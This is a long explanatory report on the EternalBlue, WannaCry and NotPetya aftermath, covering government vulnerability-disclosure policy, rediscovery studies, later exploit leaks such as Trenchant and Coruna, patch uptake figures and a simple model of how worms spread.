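Blaming NotPetya on a foreign military created a problem for insured victims, because property policies commonly exclude acts of war. Zurich American refused to pay Mondelez on these grounds, and Mondelez sued for $100 million in 2018. They settled in 2022 on confidential terms. Merck's insurers refused to cover nearly $700 million of its losses for the same reason. A New Jersey court ruled that the exclusion did not apply to NotPetya, and an appeals court agreed. The insurers appealed again but settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The lower-court rulings therefore stand, but the supreme court never decided whether an insurer can treat a cyberattack by a foreign military as an act of war.

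## The dispute over governments keeping software flaws secret

The dispute began on 14 May 2017, two days after WannaCry broke out, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for keeping software flaws secret. Defenders of the practice replied that spies need such flaws and that Microsoft had failings of its own. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited, so the case became the standard example for both sides.

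### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), since 2010. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. The security newsletter Zero Day traces the procedure's history in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The process was classified until 2014. That year, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed the process to show that the government would have reported such a flaw.

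But the agencies did not follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA reviewed flaws in those years, and that it did so without involving the White House's National Security Council. If the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, it started by early 2012, so its first decision to keep the flaw secret probably involved no other agency.

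Under the written procedure, the NSA would have sent the VEP's secretariat a description of the SMBv1 flaw and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. The Department of Homeland Security might object that hospitals use the affected versions of Windows, while the CIA might want to use the flaw itself. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to report it. Otherwise, the board reconsiders the flaw every year, or within one business day if it learns that criminals or a foreign government are using it.

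The board includes the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. Software companies and the public have no seats. Civil liberties groups complained about this in 2016, after a lawsuit forced the government to release the 2010 charter.

The US government published a new charter on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes it as a response to demands for openness, which had grown after the Shadow Brokers leak. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosing a flaw unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it, and puts the National Security Council in charge of the process.

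An annex lists what the board should weigh. The members ask how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, and how likely others are to discover or learn of the flaw. They also estimate how many machines would still lack a patch a year after its release. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. They must also consider how US companies and foreign allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

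The annex has no formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even vendors struggle to judge the risk, because they don't know how many other companies have built the faulty code into medical devices or banking machines. An agency can also exclude a flaw from the board's review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. It then has to report only that it has excluded the flaw.

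### What the published figures reveal

The government long claimed to disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed but published no counts. Congress then required annual figures, and in early 2025 Senator Ron Wyden published the first set, which still appears to be the latest. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. The review board had considered 29 of them for the first time and reconsidered 10 from earlier years.

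The office did not publish how many flaws the government kept. If the government disclosed over 90 percent of the flaws it first reviewed that year, the 29 disclosures mean it kept at most three new ones. But it also had an unknown number from earlier years, in addition to the ten it disclosed. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens of zero-days rather than hundreds or thousands, which is consistent with these numbers.

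The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight. An agency could report nine flaws in little-used products, keep secret one like the flaw EternalBlue exploited, and truthfully claim to have disclosed 90 percent. The office does not know how many of the 39 flaws vendors later patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

The reporting requirement is the only part of the process written into law, so a president can change the rest. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default, since it had promised more offensive hacking. There is no public evidence that it has done so. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, which the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes as a voluntary clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the repair of flaws in critical infrastructure.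 It does not replace the VEP, which determines whether the government tells a vendor about a flaw it has found. Two months later, Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, called for changes to the VEP because they expected AI to uncover many new flaws.

### Microsoft's case for disclosure

Smith's post of 14 May 2017, *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, compared the theft of the NSA's exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. He accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for securing its products, but said customers also had to install updates.

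The missile comparison better supports the view that the NSA should have protected its tools than Smith's demand that it give them up. If someone stole a Tomahawk, people would ask why the military had guarded it so badly, and few would conclude that the military should have told every other country how to stop one.

The stronger argument for disclosure is that keeping a software flaw secret leaves other people's computers vulnerable, whereas storing a missile in an American depot doesn't make a British hospital less safe. The flaw behind EternalBlue was already in the hospital's server, and it stayed there because the NSA didn't disclose it. The hospital could not protect itself against a flaw it didn't know about, and it had no say in the NSA's decision.

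On 17 May, a group of Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act (Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking). It would have written the review board into law, so that a president could not abolish it on his own, and made the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department is responsible for defence, its chair. It would also have required reports to Congress, with a public version, but would not have obliged the NSA to disclose any particular flaw. The bill died in committee. The board's new charter, issued six months after the bill was introduced, adopted some of the same openness without the legal guarantees.

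### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret when he published the new charter. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him as writing that the government might need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Joyce had run Tailored Access Operations, so he knew what such tools could do but also had reason to value them highly. Daniel had made a similar case in 2014, writing that disclosing a flaw could mean losing intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. He added that building up a huge stockpile while leaving the internet vulnerable would not be in the national interest.

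Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, were more hostile to the process. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, published by Lawfare in August 2016, they dismissed it as thin public relations cover that served neither intelligence work nor defence well.

Disclosing a flaw can also expose past operations that used it. Once Microsoft has patched the flaw, security companies can work out what an attack on it looks like and search old recordings of network traffic for signs of one. A foreign ministry might then learn that the NSA had been reading its files for years, and which files it had read.

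Rival governments would probably not follow an American example either. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, which may let Chinese intelligence agencies use them before a patch is ready. This weakens Smith's proposal for an international agreement, because nobody could easily check whether a government was hiding a flaw. But it doesn't show that keeping a particular flaw secret makes Americans safer, since American hospitals are better off with the patch if China finds the same flaw.

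People also commonly argue that disclosure achieves little because so many users don't install patches. WannaCry seems to support this, since it spread so widely two months after the patch. But if patches go uninstalled, the NSA also loses less by disclosing a flaw. It can still use EternalBlue against a ministry that ignores Microsoft's updates. The agency loses access to careful targets first, and those may be the ones it most wants to spy on. Even partial patching helps defenders, because it slows a worm down.

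Microsoft's critics also thought it was in no position to lecture the NSA. Alex Abdo, a lawyer at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that the company should not escape responsibility for selling a vulnerable product. Others pointed out that Microsoft had kept its Windows XP patch for paying customers until WannaCry struck. The complaint is fair, because Microsoft was also leaving people exposed for its own reasons. But hardly any of the infected computers ran XP, so an earlier free patch would have done little to stop WannaCry. Microsoft's conduct also doesn't settle whether the NSA should have reported the flaw.

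### How often others find the same flaw

An agency can keep a flaw secret at little risk to the public if nobody else is likely to find it and the agency keeps it from leaking. But secrecy leaves people open to attacks that a patch could have prevented when others often find the same flaws. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often that happens and reached very different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examines data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group that developed the exploits. Zero Day describes the source as a seller whose flaws were available to the US government. Ablon and Bogart checked public records to see whether anyone else had since disclosed each flaw. In a typical year, outsiders had found and disclosed about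 5.7 percent of the flaws. Over the whole 14 years, the figure was about 40 percent. The exploits worked for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

In their paper *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, the software that contained Heartbleed. When two people independently report the same flaw, developers usually mark one report as a duplicate, so the researchers counted the duplicates in the developers' own records. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the flaws were found by a second person within a year.

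For a collection of 100 flaws, this is the difference between about six rediscoveries a year and 15 to 20. Much of the gap probably exists because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. Anyone can read most of the code behind Chrome or Android, and their makers pay for bug reports, so many people search the same code with similar automated tools and often find the same mistakes. RAND's data came from skilled specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and who could make more money by avoiding those others were likely to find.

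The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed any rival group that found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, but people have little reason to report a flaw again once a developer has fixed it. Both methods therefore probably miss some rediscoveries. Neither group had the NSA's own collection of flaws, on which the policy depends. The government could help fill this gap by publishing how often others find the flaws it has kept secret.

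EternalBlue resembles RAND's flaws more closely, because the Windows source code was private and the exploit needed three separate bugs. If r is the yearly chance that someone else finds a flaw, and r stays constant, the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − r)^5. This is about 25 percent at RAND's rate and 56 to 67 percent at the higher estimates. These figures are rough, and the same calculation would overstate RAND's own 14-year result, but they suggest the NSA had a reasonable chance of keeping the flaw to itself for five years. No public evidence shows that anyone else discovered it independently in that time.

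The NSA, however, lost its tools by means other than rediscovery. The Shadow Brokers had stolen copies, and Buckeye and APT31 had apparently obtained NSA exploits from attacks or by theft. Neither study measured these risks. An agency that relied only on RAND's 5.7 percent figure would have underestimated the danger of keeping EternalBlue, and that danger probably grew each time the agency used the exploit.

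### If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012

If the NSA had told Microsoft in early 2012, the company would probably have released a patch that year. Windows XP still had two years of free support left, so its users would have received the patch too. The owners of Windows 7 machines, WannaCry's main victims, would have had around five years to install it instead of 59 days. Some still would not have installed it. Microsoft patched a similar flaw in October 2008, and security companies were still finding Conficker, a worm that exploited that flaw, on many computers in 2016. But a worm needs enough vulnerable machines to keep spreading, and far fewer machines would have been vulnerable to EternalBlue in 2017.

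If Microsoft had patched EternalBlue's flaw in 2012, somebody might have studied the update and built a worm, much as Conficker appeared about a month after the 2008 patch. They would have had to write the exploit themselves, though, whereas WannaCry's makers could copy a working one. Reporting only EternalBlue's flaw would also have left EternalRomance working, because it used a different error in the same software. The Shadow Brokers would still have published EternalRomance, and attackers might have built their worm around it. Microsoft might have found the second error while fixing the first, but the NSA could only have been sure that both would be fixed if it reported both.

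If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, its access to targets would have shrunk gradually over five years. Its other exploits would have replaced some of the lost access, but perhaps not all of it. The agency has never revealed what it learned through EternalBlue, so outsiders cannot compare the value of that intelligence with the damage from WannaCry.

The choice was much easier once the NSA discovered the theft in the summer of 2016. It could no longer assume that EternalBlue was secret, and targets might soon learn how to detect it. If the agency had warned Microsoft that August and the company had needed two or three months to write a patch, computer owners would have had about six months to install it before WannaCry. The NSA would have lost only a few more months of using an exploit that thieves might already have had.

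## The leaked tools after 2017 and later leaks of state exploits

Criminals were still using the leaked tools in the autumn of 2017, even though WannaCry and NotPetya had made EternalBlue famous, because enough machines still lacked Microsoft's half-year-old patch. From at least 5 September 2017, the operators of Retefe, a program that steals from online bank accounts, used EternalBlue to get from one infected PC to others on the same network. The copies installed this way did not contain the exploit, so they could not keep spreading as a worm would.

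On 24 October the Bad Rabbit ransomware, disguised as an Adobe Flash update, struck mainly in Russia and Ukraine. It spread within networks through stolen passwords and EternalRomance, though some accounts wrongly name EternalBlue. The MS17-010 patch had fixed the flaws that both exploits used. Other criminals installed cryptocurrency miners, as Adylkuzz's operators had done in the spring. A miner earns money only while it runs, so its operators try to avoid notice, and the owner may not learn that the machine is unpatched until someone uses the same flaw for a more damaging attack.

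In early 2018 Sean Dillon of RiskSense adapted two of the leaked exploits, EternalRomance and EternalChampion, to work on every version of Windows since Windows 2000, and released them for the testing program Metasploit. His versions removed much of the protection that newer versions of Windows had given unpatched machines in 2017.

### What detection and exposure counts measure

Two years after the leak, security companies were still reporting large numbers of attacks that used EternalBlue. The Verge cited a 2019 report by WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, which found that use of the exploit was increasing, especially against US targets.

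Counts like this usually include attempts that a security company's software blocked on its customers' machines, so they can rise without anyone new being infected. Suppose one PC infected with a worm tries 10,000 internet addresses a day. If 100 of those addresses belong to customers of the same security company, the company records 100 attacks a day, or 36,500 a year, even if all 100 customers have installed the patch. A company testing its own network with EternalBlue can trigger the same alerts. The count also excludes machines without security software, which are probably the most likely to be infected.

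WeLiveSecurity also reported that almost a million machines were still using SMBv1. That isn't a count of vulnerable machines either, because MS17-010 fixed SMBv1 without turning it off, so the count can include patched servers on which EternalBlue doesn't work. Internet scans also miss unpatched machines behind firewalls. The figure is seven years old, and the number has probably fallen as people have replaced old computers.

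### The dispute over Baltimore

In May 2019 attackers encrypted thousands of computers belonging to the city of Baltimore, just north of the NSA's headquarters. They demanded 13 bitcoin, about $100,000, which the city refused to pay. The attack shut down the city's email and disrupted water bills, property sales and health alerts. According to Technical.ly (2019), Nicole Perlroth and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times on 25 May that EternalBlue was a "key component" of the malware, citing security experts briefed on the case. The president of the city council responded to the report by asking Maryland's governor to seek federal disaster aid.

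Other specialists objected within days. *Baltimore is not EternalBlue* (CyberSecPolitics, 2019), a post on former NSA scientist Dave Aitel's blog, argued that every available analysis of the ransomware, RobbinHood, described intruders installing it more or less by hand. The malware analyst Joe Stewart then obtained a sample from the attack and told the security news site Krebs on Security (2019) that it contained no EternalBlue code and could not spread across a network by itself.

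If, as Stewart found, the ransomware could not spread by itself as WannaCry did, the attackers must have used other tools to reach thousands of computers, and EternalBlue could have been one of them. In The New York Times' *N.S.A. Denies Its Cyberweapon Was Used in Baltimore Attack, Congressman Says* (2019), people involved in the investigation said that all four contractors hired by the city had found EternalBlue on its network. They said the leading theory was that the attackers had broken in through an open server, installed a backdoor, and used EternalBlue to look for valuable servers. The attackers may also have used stolen login data.

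Stewart thought this unlikely because an intruder who wants to encrypt everything at once has to stay unnoticed until then, and by 2019 security software would probably have detected EternalBlue. He added that a target might already have the patch, but this argument was weaker for Baltimore, which had apparently never installed it.

The NSA told Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, it had no evidence that EternalBlue had played a role. The agency had an obvious interest in that answer, but Senator Chris Van Hollen said after a briefing that several federal agencies had investigated and concluded that the attackers did not use EternalBlue. CyberScoop's *Sen. Van Hollen* said it was unclear whether the NSA was relying on its own knowledge or on the FBI's investigation.

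The contractors and the federal agencies could both have been right. Finding EternalBlue on a network shows that somebody used it or left it there, but not that the same people installed the ransomware. A network that had gone two years without the patch could easily contain traces of more than one intruder.

Perlroth conceded in her 2021 book on the trade in hacking tools that the ransomware had not spread with EternalBlue. *Perlroth's book on the cyberarms market* (2021), a hostile review in Security Boulevard by the security consultant Robert Graham, quotes her as calling this a "technical detail". She complained that her critics ignored the damage the exploit had done in other towns. Graham objected that she had not corrected the original article.

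In 2025 an Iranian man, Sina Gholinejad, pleaded guilty to taking part in the RobbinHood attacks. The Justice Department's *Iranian Man Pleaded Guilty to Role in Robbinhood Ransomware* puts Baltimore's losses at more than $19 million and does not mention EternalBlue. SC Media's *Guilt admitted by RobbinHood ransomware attacker* says the group got into its victims' networks through administrator accounts or vulnerabilities, but that doesn't establish how it moved within Baltimore's network. EternalBlue probably did not spread the ransomware there, but the contractors' reported finding still needs an explanation.

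Even if the attackers did use EternalBlue, the city had been able to install the patch for more than two years. Rob Joyce, by then an adviser to the NSA's director, said that network administrators were responsible for keeping systems patched. Ruppersberger responded to similar criticism of the city by saying that patching can be hard and takes resources many local governments don't have.

### What changed in defence

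Several changes since 2017 have made computers less dependent on administrators for their security. In the autumn of that year, Microsoft stopped installing the server part of SMBv1 by default on new copies of Windows 10. A new office PC therefore ignores EternalBlue's messages even if nobody has configured it carefully. The change did not protect existing Windows 7 machines, or offices that turn SMBv1 back on because an old scanner needs it to save files.

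Windows 10 also installs updates automatically on home computers. Microsoft introduced this in 2015, so the attacks did not cause the change. It covered more people as they replaced Windows 7. Large organisations usually still decide when to install updates, and they have the same reasons to delay as before.

In May 2019, facing another possible worm, Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the software for controlling a Windows computer remotely. This time it released free patches for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 immediately, instead of waiting for an attack as it had in 2017. Krebs on Security reported that on 30 May Microsoft reminded customers that WannaCry had arrived almost two months after the relevant fix, so the lack of attacks so far did not mean they were safe.

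In the United States, CISA began publishing its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in November 2021. It lists flaws that attackers have used and sets federal civilian agencies a deadline for fixing each one. The original rule generally allowed two weeks for new flaws and six months for older ones. The catalogue helps administrators decide what to patch first, but a flaw enters it only after somebody has noticed an attack, and the deadlines do not bind cities, hospitals or companies. CISA added EternalBlue's flaw in February 2022, almost five years after Microsoft patched it.

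In England, the health department agreed a deal with Microsoft in 2018 to move NHS organisations to Windows 10. Trusts also had to confirm within 48 hours that they had a plan for dealing with NHS Digital's most serious security warnings. This gave the department a formal check that it had lacked during WannaCry. The check doesn't show whether a trust has installed a patch, but it does identify trusts that haven't responded.

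### The exploits stolen from Trenchant

These changes help mainly once a vendor has written a patch. They offer much less protection if someone steals an exploit and sells it quietly, as Peter Williams did. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA, was an executive at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits and sells them only to the US government and its allies. CyberScoop reported that Williams sold at least eight of its exploits or parts of exploits to a broker in Russia between 2022 and 2025.

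Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which keeps outsiders out but does little against an employee with authorized access. Williams copied the files onto a portable drive at the offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them encrypted to the buyer. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, he signed the contracts as "John Taylor". The first was worth about $240,000, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million. Some of the money depended on the exploits continuing to work. In one case he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, because a vendor's update can disable an exploit and a skilled developer can sometimes work around the update.

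In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. Williams became general manager that month, and the company put him in charge of the internal investigation. The investigation found no break-in, but it did find that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, although he knew the FBI was investigating. He confessed that August when agents confronted him with the evidence, and in 2026 a court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

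The investigation was more successful than the search for the Shadow Brokers because it found the thief within a year and stopped further sales, but it did not recover the tools. The US Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero, a company that openly trades in exploits, and imposed sanctions on it and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to US officials, Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. The Treasury also sanctioned a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on US hospitals, for helping Zelenyuk. That suggests one way the tools could reach criminals, but it isn't evidence that they did.

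The extent of the resulting harm is unknown. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, a prosecutor said foreign attackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims, but she named none. The department put Trenchant's loss at more than $35 million, a figure that excludes harm to anyone whose devices were attacked. According to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Williams's defence claimed he had sold only the products he thought "least likely to create harm".

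Court records do not identify the software the exploits attacked, so outsiders cannot tell whether its makers have fixed the flaws, how long that took, or which devices are still exposed. When the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, criminals and security companies both got copies, and any administrator could find out which patch to install. A broker, like a spy agency, has a reason to keep an exploit secret. Secrecy limits how many attackers get the tool, but their victims may have no patch to install.

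### Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit with three known users

Researchers know far more about Coruna, a collection of 23 iPhone exploits, because criminals using it carelessly left the developers' testing version on one of their sites, which included the kit's name and the code names of its exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three sets of attackers in 2025. In February, Google captured part of it when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it against chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users from a particular area. By the end of the year, the criminals, who operated from China, had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites to attack visitors with vulnerable iPhones wherever they were.

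The victim only has to open the web page. A hidden part of the page identifies the iPhone's model and software version and selects exploits to match. The attack needs several exploits in a row, called a chain, because an iPhone's browser has only limited access to the rest of the phone. On iOS 17.2, for example, an exploit called "cassowary" breaks into the browser and "seedbell_17" gets past a check designed to stop attackers from redirecting the program. "Gruber" then attacks the kernel, and another exploit defeats a further layer of memory protection.

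The attack fails if any one exploit in its chain is missing. The kit therefore fails on iOS 17.3, which fixed the flaws behind cassowary and Gruber, even though some of its other exploits still work on that version. Apple released iOS 17.3 on 22 January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit and nearly two years before the criminals' campaign. But attackers were already using cassowary's flaw before the fix, and Google does not say when Apple learned of most of the others, so it is hard to judge how quickly Apple patched them.

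Phones running iOS 13, released in 2019, through iOS 17.2.1 remained exposed. The version number is an imperfect guide because Apple also repairs older versions separately. iOS 16.7.5, for instance, includes the browser fix from iOS 17.3. But Google shows the kit infecting an iPhone on iOS 15.8.5, so a late update to an old version did not always help. The kit stopped if the user was browsing privately or had switched on Lockdown Mode, a setting that disables some features to make the phone harder to attack. Google did not publish a count of infected phones, though Kaspersky's *Coruna* warned that millions of people with unpatched devices were at risk.

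The Chinese group used the kit much as WannaCry's makers had used EternalBlue, attaching its own program to exploits that others had built. The program searched notes and pictures for financial information and targeted 18 apps, mostly cryptocurrency wallets. Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one group to the next but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Two weeks later, Google reported that several groups had also adopted another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword.

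It is uncertain who built Coruna. Its developers wrote their notes in fluent English, which is weak evidence of where they worked. Kaspersky found a better clue: one of the five kernel exploits was an updated version of an exploit from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign the company had discovered on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi. Kaspersky found that the code itself matched. This is stronger evidence than the use of the same two flaws, which had been public since 2023, so another team could have written a new exploit for them. The updated exploit also checked for iOS 17.2 and for processors released in late 2023, although Apple had already fixed the flaws in an earlier version of iOS. Those checks make sense only if the developers built all five exploits from shared source code and added the checks for the newer exploits.

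Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both campaigns. Somebody who had obtained the original source code could also have continued the work, although adding new exploits in the same style would have taken considerable skill. Kaspersky thinks the kit was originally for espionage, but neither Kaspersky nor Google names a government or company as its maker. The public evidence also does not show that Coruna was among the tools Williams sold, although both cases involve exploits that reached Russian users.

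## What limited the damage

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done far more damage. Microsoft had released a patch before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and Hutchins triggered WannaCry's kill switch on the first afternoon of the attack. Firewalls, antivirus software and backups protected some networks, and the attackers made mistakes. Judging how much each factor mattered requires estimating what would have happened without it. For the patch, that estimate depends on how many machines had installed it.

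### How many machines had the patch

Nobody seems to have published the share of Windows machines that had the patch, MS17-010, on 14 April, the day EternalBlue became public. The closest evidence comes from Qualys, a security company whose customers scan their networks for known flaws. Cisco (2018) published a graph of how many machines those scans found without the patch. The number jumped in mid-March as customers started looking, then fell gradually as they installed the patch. It nearly doubled after 14 April because Qualys used part of the leaked exploit to build a new network test, which found machines that earlier scans had missed. The graph doesn't show how many machines Qualys checked in total, so it gives no percentage.

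Graham (2018), a Qualys product director, notes in the post *Recline on the Qualys Couch* that widespread patching began only after WannaCry. By late May, few machines belonging to Qualys customers still lacked the patch. A few days of headlines had prompted more patching among these customers than four weeks with a working exploit in public. They were paying to look for missing patches, so other organisations were probably slower.

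In a survey of more than 400 US IT professionals, reported by SecurityWeek, 77 percent said they installed patches within a month of release. If they had done so with MS17-010, about three-quarters of their organisations would have had the patch by the day of the leak. But respondents may have described their usual routine and overlooked exceptions, such as an old PC in a warehouse.

The best figures for 12 May come from the antivirus company Avast. *Avast Wi-Fi Inspector can tell you if your PC is vulnerable*, by Sramek, Jursa and Rypacek, used scans from 8 to 18 May and found that 74 percent of Windows XP PCs were still open to EternalBlue, compared with 68 percent for Vista, 55 percent for Windows 7, 22 percent for Windows 8 and 4 percent for Windows 10. Bitsight's *How the Impact of WannaCry Ransomware Was Felt Around the World* gives the smoother automatic updates in Windows 10 as one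 reason more of those machines would have had the patch. The shares on the morning of 12 May were probably somewhat higher than Avast's averages, which include six days after the outbreak, when many people were hurrying to patch. Many of Avast's users are households, so offices may have done better or worse.

WannaCry's exploit did not work on Windows 10 and worked best on Windows 7. On the morning of the attack, 55 percent of Windows 7 PCs were still vulnerable, so Microsoft's patch had protected at most 45 percent of them.

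The patch did more good over the following days, because an administrator who saw the news on Friday could install it over the weekend. Microsoft had released it 65 days after the Shadow Brokers listed their files in January. If Microsoft had first heard of the flaw on 14 April and taken just as long, the patch would have arrived on 18 June, five weeks after WannaCry. Microsoft would surely have worked faster, but until it finished, hospitals would have had to stay offline or turn off SMBv1 and anything that depended on it.

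The count of vulnerable machines closest in time to NotPetya's attack on 27 June is from the first half of July. It comes from Eternal Blues, a free scanner that security researcher Elad Erez had released so people could check their own networks. The scanner found 60,000 vulnerable machines among about 537,000 that responded, or 11 percent, according to Help Net Security's *EternalBlue vulnerability scanner statistics reveal there are exposed hosts worldwide*. The people who ran it were worried enough to check, so the share elsewhere was probably higher. A year after WannaCry, Avast still found 29 percent of computers vulnerable, Tech Monitor reported.

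A company could patch nearly all its machines and still be exposed to NotPetya. SecurityWeek describes a network of around 10,000 machines where the scanner found two that were still vulnerable. NotPetya could spread from just one of these if an IT administrator had recently logged in to it. Erez told Threatpost that nobody with 10,000 computers could be sure of having patched them all without a tool to check.

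### How patching slows a worm

A simple model shows why partial patching can achieve either very little or a great deal. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used it to study a worm called Code Red, and Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, derived it from the way a worm looks for targets. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases:

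dI/dt = K · I · (V − I) / Ω

In this equation, I is the number of infected machines, V is the number that were vulnerable at the start, K is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, and Ω is the number of addresses it chooses from. The left side is the number of new infections per second. Each try has a (V − I)/Ω chance of reaching a vulnerable, uninfected machine. One infected machine therefore infects K(V − I)/Ω others per second on average, and I machines infect I times as many.

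At the start I is tiny, so V − I is almost the same as V, and the infections double every 0.693 × Ω/(K × V) seconds, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose each machine tries 10 addresses a second (K), 1 million machines are vulnerable (V), and the worm picks from all 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion (Ω). The infections first double in about five minutes. If patches cut the vulnerable machines to 100,000, the first doubling takes about 50 minutes. Growth slows later as the worm runs out of targets, and it can never infect more than V machines.

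The table shows this example with a kill switch added. The worm starts on a single machine, and the switch stops it after 7 hours and 19 minutes, the time between the first known WannaCry infection and Hutchins's registration of the address.

| Vulnerable machines | First doubling | Half of them infected | Infected when the switch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 1 hour 39 minutes | 1,000,000 |
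| 500,000 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 8 minutes | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | 13 hours 44 minutes | about 460 |

Patching half the machines saves only that half, because the worm still reaches all the others before the kill switch takes effect. Patching nine in ten saves those 900,000 and almost all of the remaining 100,000, because the worm hasn't had time to find them. In the equation, patching lowers V, which slows the worm and reduces the maximum number of victims. A kill switch reduces K to zero, which stops the worm at once but leaves V unchanged. If the switch fails, the worm can start spreading again among the same unpatched machines.

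Staniford and colleagues found the slowing effect in real data. When Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers on 19 July 2001, each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others an hour. The worm stopped spreading at midnight and resumed on 1 August, at an initial rate of only about 0.7. Its code had not changed, so the researchers concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40 percent of its earlier level. Both rates are rough because they were estimated from traffic reaching one organisation.

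Rapid7 (2017), a security company that scans the internet, found over 800,000 Windows machines that accepted SMB messages from the internet. It cited other researchers' estimate that up to 30 percent were vulnerable, but warned that the true share might be higher. Using 30 percent gives a realistic V for WannaCry of about 240,000 machines. If each infected machine made 10 tries a second, the number of infections would first double in 21 minutes. If all 800,000 machines had been vulnerable, the first doubling would have taken six minutes.

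But the model covers only worms that spread across the open internet by picking random addresses. Zou and colleagues left out congestion and people's efforts to stop the worm, and they treated all the machines behind a shared internet address as one. Staniford and colleagues ignored any spread behind firewalls, which is where WannaCry did much of its damage. If a hospital ward's network has 250 addresses, a worm that tries 10 a second will try them all in 25 seconds, whether five or 50 of the PCs are unpatched. Inside a building, patching still reduces the number of victims, but it hardly gives anyone more time to react.

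The model fails for a worm that uses stolen passwords. For NotPetya, V included every machine that would accept the stolen login, patched or not. In a company where one administrator account worked everywhere, that could be nearly every Windows machine.

### What the kill switch stopped

Hutchins registered the address when it was just after 11 am in New York and 8 am in California. Without the kill switch, WannaCry would have kept spreading through most of the American working day. It's harder to say how many more machines it would have damaged, even from the number of contacts with the address.

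Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, reported contacts from about 727,000 internet addresses after the company filtered out irrelevant traffic. The company estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. A month after the attack, its chief executive told Congress that the figure had passed 60 million (Neino, 2017, *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*). A second Kryptos Logic report, also titled *WannaCry* (2017), put the figure at around 900 million by December but stated that it does not measure the number of systems protected.

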